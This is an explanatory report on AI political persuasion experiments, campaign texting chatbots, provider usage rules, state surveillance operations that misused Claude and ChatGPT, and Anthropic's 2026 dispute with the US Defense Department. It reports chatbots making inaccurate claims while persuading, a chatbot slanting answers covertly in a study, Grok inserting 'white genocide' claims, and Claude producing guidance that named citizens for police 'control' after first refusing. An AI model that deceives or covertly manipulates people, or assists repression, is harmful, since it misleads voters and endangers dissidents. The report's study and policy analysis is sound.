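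The French network designed its articles to improve its sites' search rankings, and Drozdiak reports concern that foreign governments could plant material for AI chatbots to repeat. A voter might then see a network's claims in a search result or a chatbot's answer without visiting its sites, and the engagement figures behind most of these ratings would not include this exposure.

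## Experiments with chatbots that argue for a candidate

Covert operators mostly struggled to get real people to read their material. Persuasion researchers avoid this problem by paying people to talk to a chatbot, so they can measure its effect on people who are already listening. Science and Nature published two large experiments of this kind in December 2025. Studies in 2026 added professional human persuaders, follow-ups months later and a trial in which the chatbot hid its purpose.

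### Measuring a change of opinion

The larger experiment, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers recruited participants between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, according to a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025).

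A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbot's effect is the difference between this group's average rating at the end and the average rating of the group that talked to the chatbot. If the control group averages 50 and the chatbot group 60, the effect is ten points. Comparing people only with their own earlier answers would be less reliable, because some change their answers for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

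The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people by about nine points, while reading a 200-word message by the same model shifted them by 6.1. Covert operations that use fake accounts and news sites mostly give people something to read, which is less persuasive than conversation.

The Nature study, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested persuasion about candidates rather than policies. More than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of political advertisements. Voters in Canada and Poland also moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods,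 can sway voters*.

Comparing chatbots with advertising favors the chatbots, because a conversation takes much more of a voter's time. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two using conversations that could last up to 500 seconds and videos of human advocates that lasted 30 to 60 seconds. An advertisement can also reach people who would never agree to a conversation.

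The American effect was less than half the average in the British study. Most Americans probably had firm opinions of Harris and Trump already, while few Britons are likely to have thought hard about all 707 positions. Participants in the Nature study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), an arm of the journal's publisher. This may have made some more cautious and others more willing to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

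### Facts worked better than tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The most successful was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

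Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training often mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, although the researchers believed the two were the same size.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the software sent the one this model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open-weight models, but only about 0.6 to that of commercial ones, which were already more persuasive.

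Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points, on average, to an effect of 8.5. The researchers tried giving the model a participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and training it on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party. The result suggests that a good general argument works nearly as well as a tailored one, although Schneier and Sanders worried in 2023 about messages tailored to one legislator, and the Malaysian platform profiled every constituency. The researchers did not test the value of choosing whom to contact, because they assigned people to chatbots at random.

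### Why the most persuasive versions were less accurate

The models' claims were mostly accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check more than 466,000 of them, and it rated 81 percent as more accurate than not. On a sample of the claims, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Accuracy fell, however, when the researchers asked the chatbots for more facts. Under the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and strategy, the researchers estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Chatbots with this combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or almost seven, were inaccurate. The average chatbot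 made 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to keep adding facts may run out of well-supported ones, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

In the Nature study, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries, according to Nature Asia (2025). In a commentary, the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggested that persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in what the models know. If so, a campaign could unintentionally spread errors even after telling its chatbot to stick to the truth.

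### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had people attempt the same persuasion task. The 56 elite debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

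| Who argued | Average effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament for the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During the coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more claims, but their improvement was too small to be statistically reliable.

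The AI's main advantage was speed. It typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants were poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought a persuader had lied had almost no connection with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

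The experiments took place entirely in writing, which suits a chatbot. A canvasser on a doorstep can also use voice and manner, and a friend or doctor who sends a message already has the reader's trust. The result is therefore strong evidence about text conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence that a campaign should replace its volunteers with chatbots.

Most of the effect also faded. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A lasting effect of two points from a single conversation is still unusual, but a campaign would gain more by holding its conversations shortly before people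 vote.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that hid its purpose

In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. People noticed because the claims were out of place. A company could be subtler by having its chatbot slant its answers only when a subject came up naturally.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own chatbot, which worked much like ChatGPT. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026.

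In one of the three groups, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other two groups in the experiment chatted about autumn.

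The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as a ballot proposal. The open conversation changed this hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden persuasion changed it by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

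The covertly persuasive chatbot rarely had an opportunity to discuss basic income. Participants in its group had more than 92,000 sessions with it, but after five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of them. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to every group's version, which increased the share to 60 percent. They had chosen basic income because it fits conversations about jobs, money and AI. Abortion or immigration would probably have come up less often.

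Lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference. If the hidden persuasion affected only the 60 percent who encountered it, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old, which favoured the open conversation. In a separate test, a chatbot presented social media favourably, and 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as that of the hidden persuasion.

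Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right for campaigns, which have to persuade people to start a conversation. The conclusion is less reassuring about the companies that run chatbots, because they already have hundreds of millions of users and would not need a large effect on each one. The trial covered only one subject, and its participants were paid to use an unfamiliar service, but it is the best evidence so far on this kind of influence. It suggests that a company would have trouble achieving much without being as obvious as Grok.

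### From one conversation to an election

Suppose a campaign has a chatbot as persuasive as those in the experiments. The numbers in this example are all assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote in the election | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| People the campaign texts | One voter in three | 1,000,000 |
| People who have a conversation | 1 percent of those it texts | 10,000 |
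| Average shift among those people | 10 points out of 100 | 10 points |
| Average shift across all voters | 10,000 × 10 ÷ 3,000,000 | 0.033 points |

Estimating the effect on votes requires another assumption, for example that 4 percent of the people who had a conversation switch from the opponent to the campaign's candidate. Those 400 people would change the margin by 800 votes, because each takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That is less than 0.03 percent of all votes cast. If the conversations took place a month before the election and only 40 percent of the effect remained, the margin would change by 320 votes.

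A chatbot twice as persuasive would change the margin by 1,600 votes instead of 800. Getting 10 percent of people to talk to the chatbot would change it by 8,000. The campaign would therefore gain much more by finding people willing to talk than by improving a chatbot that already persuades well.

An effect this small can still matter in a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But the example may overstate the effect, because it assumes that the people who reply are as persuadable as participants in an experiment. Many may already support the candidate, and others may reply only to complain.

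### Why a changed attitude may not change a vote

An average shift of ten points on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate could produce many new votes or almost none, depending on where people started. A voter who moves from 20 to 35 still prefers the other candidate, but a smaller move from 48 to 52 may be enough to make someone switch sides.

The policy experiments are also limited because people choose a candidate for many reasons. Someone whom a chatbot persuades about rail fares may still vote for the same party as before, hear the opposing argument before election day, or not vote at all.

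The 21-point change in the imaginary ballot on basic income is a poor guide to real elections for similar reasons. Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against, so a person who moved from neutral to mild support counted as a new vote in favor. They chose basic income partly because few Americans had settled opinions about it. Far fewer people lack settled opinions in a presidential election.

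Some experiments have measured actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real British petitions. To study donations, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a chatbot against 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

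These results show that a chatbot can affect what people do as well as what they say. However, giving away part of a small bonus at the end of a survey takes much less effort than going to a polling station. The effect also wasn't detectable in a new donation about four and a half months later, for either the AI or the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues also note earlier research in which a chatbot's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. In that research, conversations packed with facts changed opinions most but were less effective at getting people to take political action.

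None of these experiments measured votes in a real election. A campaign could measure the effect on turnout by texting a random half of its list and comparing the two halves in official records. Because the ballot is secret, it would have to use surveys or compare results between districts to estimate the effect on whom people voted for.

### Campaigns that openly text with a chatbot

Some campaigns began using such chatbots before anyone had published evidence that they win votes. In Wisconsin's Supreme Court election of April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used one to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group texted more than 1.1 million people it considered undecided, and over 10,000 (slightly under 1 percent) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The messages introduced the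 sender as "a virtual assistant" and invited questions about Taylor's record.

Taylor's margin of victory was too wide for ten thousand conversations to have produced, even if every one had changed a vote. Many of the people who replied may have voted for Taylor anyway.

The chatbot came from Convos, a company that worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half its 2026 target, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more messages. Its 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1 percent, which is similar to the rate in Wisconsin.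 The companies supplied these figures and have an interest in making them look good.

Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, but some reluctant Democrats used it too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a candidate for the House in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters. Parsi was, in the candidate's own words, "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people did not want.

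Besides persuading voters, chatbots can give campaigns information about them. Convos tells campaigns which questions and complaints come up most often, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. NPR reports that the chatbots also learn what each voter wants. A campaign's records may therefore link a voter's telephone number to a reply about the family's medical bills. This information may be more useful to the campaign than the conversation itself, since the campaign can use it in later messages.

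Convos encourages its clients to say in the first text that an AI is involved, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose this, but no federal rule does. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional political texting company, told NPR that using generative AI to talk to voters was unethical and that a disclaimer would only partly help. Justice competes with the companies that sell these chatbots, but his doubt about disclaimers is reasonable, since disclosure alone would not correct the inaccurate claims that participants in the experiments failed to notice.

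### What providers' rules allow

OpenAI forbids this kind of chatbot. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bar anyone from using its services to run a public chatbot for a campaign, automate outreach or decide which voter should receive which message. OpenAI also forbids writing personalised messages in bulk, even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

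OpenAI allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for internal work, such as summarising polls, analysing data and planning events, and to draft speeches or brainstorm slogans for a person to deliver. OpenAI says its limits on campaign use are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI does not accept political advertising on its platform.

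These rules target conversations with voters, the use that worked best in the experiments, but let campaigns use AI for most of their office work. The boundary is less clear in practice, because a campaign can ask ChatGPT for talking points and give them to a hundred volunteers, who then text voters by hand. Volunteers are slower than a chatbot, though, and speed was the chatbot's main advantage over the debaters.

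Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) similarly prohibited the use of the company's products for campaigning and lobbying. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) concentrates instead on the risk that Claude might give biased answers to people who ask it about politics.

A campaign that a provider turns away can use an open-weight model. In the 2025 experiments, drafting several replies and sending the most promising one raised the effect of a small Llama model from about six points to nine. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. They warned that people with little computing power could use such models to get around the safeguards on commercial ones.

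## Chatbots in the work of police and state security

Police and intelligence agencies collect information about people without their consent, and some now use chatbots to sort it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese case, GTG-14021, and links the users involved to city police and a local office of state security, the service responsible for espionage and political threats. They used Claude for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent.

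Their targets inside China included people who file formal complaints about officials. They also watched pro-democracy figures in Hong Kong, organisers of events commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, Western human rights groups, and organisations that speak for the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang.

### Who was using Claude

GTG-14021 covers three linked operations. A city's cyber police unit monitored online opinion, a police academy student wrote guidance on how to deal with particular citizens, and a state security bureau reported on activists abroad.

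Anthropic gives no confidence level for the link to the authorities, although it does for some other Chinese cases. Two of the operations connected through the same point on a commercial VPN, which hides its users' locations, but this is weak evidence because many customers share the same connection point. The cyber police unit could also query a government surveillance database, which suggests that it was an official body or at least a contractor for one.

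The student's work affected individuals most directly. After refusing an earlier request, Claude produced guidance naming 10 private citizens for what the security services call "control". The guidance sorted them into categories, including people to intercept before they could file a complaint, people to summon for coercive questioning, and people whose movements and messages the police should watch. The guidance could have been coursework, but Anthropic treats the 10 people as real targets and does not report whether the police acted on it.

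### From a web page to an official briefing

The cyber police unit used Claude Code with "skills", which are saved instructions for recurring tasks. The agent collected material through a web browser, queried the government database and wrote a daily report on politically sensitive incidents for the unit's supervisors. It tracked accounts including "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", where the dissident Li Ying publishes protest footage and censored news from China.

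The state security bureau had a similar routine for people abroad. Its software visited a fixed list of civil society websites, and Claude turned the results into "situational awareness" briefings based on a government template. The briefings described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces.

Anthropic's fullest account of how such operations score material comes from a separate case, GTG-14022, which it attributes with medium confidence to a contractor for Chinese government clients. The operation processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each one for political sensitivity and rewrote it in approved language, for example by changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Some briefings recommended action by particular ministries.

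This operation mainly saved labour, since one person could read 30 articles in a day. Anthropic acknowledges that the operation involved no new capabilities and was unusual mostly for how well it fitted into a bureaucracy.

The state security bureau also had Claude write up its method as a manual for colleagues, including a prompt for making Claude act as an intelligence analyst working for the state. A manual lets the rest of an office keep using a method after the employee who invented it leaves. Anthropic sees the bureau's manual as a sign that AI is becoming part of the daily work of security services. The contractor in GTG-14022 also kept an operating manual, but two examples are too few to show how common the practice is.

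### Which jobs Claude took over

The table covers these operations and GTG-14020, a Chinese government-aligned operation against Catholics, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The last column is an inference from the kind of work involved.

| Step | What Claude did | Who would otherwise do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering posts and articles | Ran programs that collected them | Programmers or clerks |
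| Reading foreign sources | Translated and summarised them in Chinese | Linguists |
| Judging what matters | Scored items for political sensitivity | Analysts |
| Compiling files on people | Brought together biographical details, online accounts, scandals and possible leverage | Analysts |
| Writing the report | Filled in official templates using approved terms | Analysts or clerks |
| Acting on the report | Suggested measures | Police and ministries, which still have to do it |

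Ordinary software could already gather posts, but translating, judging and writing required people, who were scarce. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, points out that agencies have a limited number of linguists and analysts and so must set priorities. Someone of little importance may escape attention because nobody has time to read what they write. The people profiled in GTG-14020 ranged from senior cardinals to a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong.

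Anthropic says the unit behind GTG-14020 used to be many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. The evidence for this change is thin. The case study describes one operator running four lines of work, gives no earlier staff numbers and doesn't explain how Anthropic knows about the old teams.

The quality of these files is also unknown. GTG-1002's hackers could find out that Claude's passwords were false by trying them, but a false statement about a priest's private life is much harder to check, and the priest may suffer for it even if nobody ever checks it.

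### A march in Vancouver

Anthropic considers the state security bureau's requests about events abroad the most serious part of GTG-14021. The bureau wanted the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also asked about venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey and film screenings connected with the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference.

Organisers often publish such details so that people can attend, and Claude may have revealed nothing secret. The danger comes from who was asking, because a security service that knows where a march starts can send someone to photograph the participants and can put pressure on their relatives in China. Anthropic calls the requests "pre-operational", meaning that they looked like preparation for action at the events, but it does not report that anyone took such action.

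### One user's reports on "cyber special operations"

OpenAI learned of a much larger effort from a single ChatGPT account. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

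According to the user's reports, 300 operators worked on such campaigns in one province, and other provinces had equivalent teams. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. They published millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones.

The user mentioned more than 100 tactics. Many, such as flooding a discussion with irrelevant posts, were familiar from other influence operations. Operators used other tactics to wear down individual dissidents by insulting them, stirring up quarrels among them, targeting their mental health and filing false complaints to get their accounts suspended.

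Some of the pressure was offline. Police officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. In one case, the user wrote, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if they were authentic. In another, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident who apparently lived in the United States that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

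The campaigns also targeted foreign politicians. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

ChatGPT contributed little to this work, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the material it traced online. According to the user's reports, the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mainly with open-weight models on their own computers. One monthly report listed the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, the user's requests to improve the reports' prose gave an American company a summary of work that it could not otherwise have seen.

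The staffing figures also make it unlikely that AI has generally replaced people in this work. One province reportedly still employed 300 operators while experimenting with these models.

### What OpenAI could match to real events

An official who reports to superiors has a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore searched the internet for traces of what the user described.

| What the user's reports described | What OpenAI found |
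|---|---|
| A hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont" | The same hashtag, in small numbers, on several platforms from late October 2025 |
| A website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents, called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A site with that phrase in its logo, which OpenAI had linked in 2024 to the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage |
| A fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive | A 2023 Voice of America report that such material had spread that August, and an X account that posted an obituary in the same month |
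| Thousands of false complaints about the dissident Hui Bo, and dozens of lookalike accounts | X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for it brought up impostors |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts resembling Hui's, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| A forged US county court document, sent to a social media platform to get content removed | Nothing it could check; the user's own source said the attempt was never completed |

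The hashtag is the best evidence because it was rare and unidiomatic in Japanese and appeared online at about the time the user reported launching it. One X account that used it had earlier insulted two other targets the user had described, Li Ying and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The restriction on Hui's account is weaker evidence, since X could have imposed it for another reason. The obituary was already public knowledge, so the user could in theory have claimed credit for somebody else's work.

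The user also reported that of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 percent) received over 300 shares or comments. An official who was only boasting would probably have left out such weak results. The campaign against Takaichi did badly too. None of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the user wrote that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

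View counts are a poor measure of the harassment's effect, however, because it can work even if only the target reads it. The user's reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not verify this, and the accounts of Li and Hui were still active at the end of November 2025.

Li was also among the people the cyber police unit in GTG-14021 was tracking with Claude. Two American companies thus found the same dissident in the prompts of different Chinese users. This supports both companies' accounts of whom the Chinese authorities are interested in, though it does not show that the users worked together.

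### Recruiting informants in Syria

The operator in GTG-14010 used Claude to approach people directly. Anthropic describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government and thinks, with low confidence, that a contractor ran it for state security. Its main targets in Syria were Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army. China regards their units as terrorist groups. The operator wanted informants who could get close to the fighters.

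The operator used other software to copy conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into structured notes in Chinese and profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator also picked out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Only someone with access to China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

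Claude then helped plan several days of messages, in which the operator offered payment for reports on the units. It drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check whether the dialect, military terms and psychology were convincing. Claude declined some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation.

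These conversations are stronger evidence than the daily briefings that AI replaced a specialist, because the operator could not have held them alone. An intelligence service can hire an Arabic speaker, but probably not one for every contractor. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant. Claude also played the expert who checked its Arabic, so it could easily have missed mistakes it made while drafting.

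### Sorting people for a customer

GTG-54009 was a commercial project. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes belonged to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company, or to someone working for it. The user was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, probably for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf.

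The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude estimated each author's location, political leaning and social group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), and attached a confidence rating to each estimate. The platform then produced briefings in formal Arabic, in the style of a government report, with suggestions for countering unwelcome opinions.

A confidence rating can make a guess seem more reliable than it is. Anthropic published no figures on how often the labels were right, and a few posts may reveal little about their author. Someone who jokes about the Iranian government could end up in the wrong category, and a customer who sees only the finished briefing would have no way to notice the mistake.

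The user also prepared more than 255 fake personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic suspects they were meant to help the company get into private groups. It bases this partly on an S2T brochure from leaked Colombian military files, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on in 2023. The brochure advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate WhatsApp and Telegram groups, followed by attempts to break into members' devices. Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had taken these later steps against real targets.

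### Phone interception software for Mali

In Mali, a Claude subscriber built Lakana 360, a system that can monitor the whole country's telephones. Anthropic believes the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako, the capital, working with the state intelligence service. The system covers all three national mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards, though many people own more than one.

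Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and alert its users when someone on a watch list enters a chosen area. It also matches people against the national biometric register. The French-speaking hacktivist's search engine also combined records, but Lakana 360 draws on a state's own databases and continuous access to its telephone networks.

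A system in Mali lets an officer enter any telephone number and receive a file on its owner written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but the component that writes the files no longer checks for a court order because the operator asked for that check to be removed. The system can keep the data indefinitely. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

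Anthropic says that Claude did most of the project's engineering. A national interception system would normally need a team of specialists, so this greatly reduced the number of people needed, even if the consultant was a skilled programmer. But software can't intercept a call without access to the network, which had to come from the state or the telephone companies.

### Analysing people and building the tools

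Lakana 360 uses a model that runs on the intelligence service's own computers, so it does not need Claude to write its files. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the service had already installed the system and could keep using it.

Banning an account is more effective when the user relies on Claude to analyse people than when Claude writes interception software. The bureau in GTG-14021 needed Claude for every briefing, and the operator in Syria needed it for each reply, so losing the account interrupts such work, at least for a while. The provider can also see whom the user is interested in and could warn those people. When Claude writes interception software, the provider sees mostly code and may never learn whose calls the finished system records.

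An Iranian case in Anthropic's report, GTG-34007, involved both data analysis and software development. One unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. A separate unit in Qom used Claude to build a browser extension that looked like a prayer timetable but collected the identities of social media users. A ban from Claude could have prevented further analysis of tweets, but it could not have stopped an extension that was already in use.

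Code is also harder to judge from the prompts, because a program that matches telephone numbers with names could serve a delivery company or the secret police. But such tools affect far more people than one analyst's reports, so a provider that watches mainly for requests about named dissidents will miss some of the most harmful work.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic could close these accounts because their users had broken its rules. The US government was an approved customer, and its dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about domestic surveillance that might be legal.

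US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

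The surveillance restriction protected only Americans. A Canadian at a march in Vancouver would have gained nothing from it.

#### Anthropic's case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that AI had changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a public statement, Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

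The legal argument depends on the shortage of analysts that CEPA describes. Suppose an agency lawfully holds records on 100 million people and has 50 analysts. They can study only a few of those people closely. With a language model, the agency could produce a file on every one of them without collecting anything new, so a law that only restricts collection would not stop it. Operators in the Chinese cases were already using Claude to do the reading and writing.

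#### The government's case

*Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* quotes the department's chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, who wrote that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, though there might be no time for that during a military operation.

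Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, said a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). On this view, elected officials should decide what surveillance is acceptable because the public can remove them, and Congress can change the law if it is out of date.

Anthropic replied that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions covered only broad areas of use. In practice, it could not enforce the exceptions, because it could not see the department's prompts or change or switch off a model the department had installed. It would not have noticed mass surveillance of Americans the way it noticed GTG-14021, so the contract was its only protection.

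The government has the better argument about who should write surveillance law, but that doesn't oblige a company to sell to it. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and the district court wrote that the department may choose any supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another, so the two sides could have parted without a lawsuit.

#### Two laws and two rulings

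Instead, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The department applied the label under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

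On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under the older law, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for public criticism. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to installed models. The judge also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency, the department's eavesdropping service, had begun to deploy Mythos.

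On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't use old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulation.

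Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, which do not include openly enforcing limits on a product's use. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. That pressure seems the more serious long-term consequence, because it could discourage other companies from even asking for limits on surveillance.

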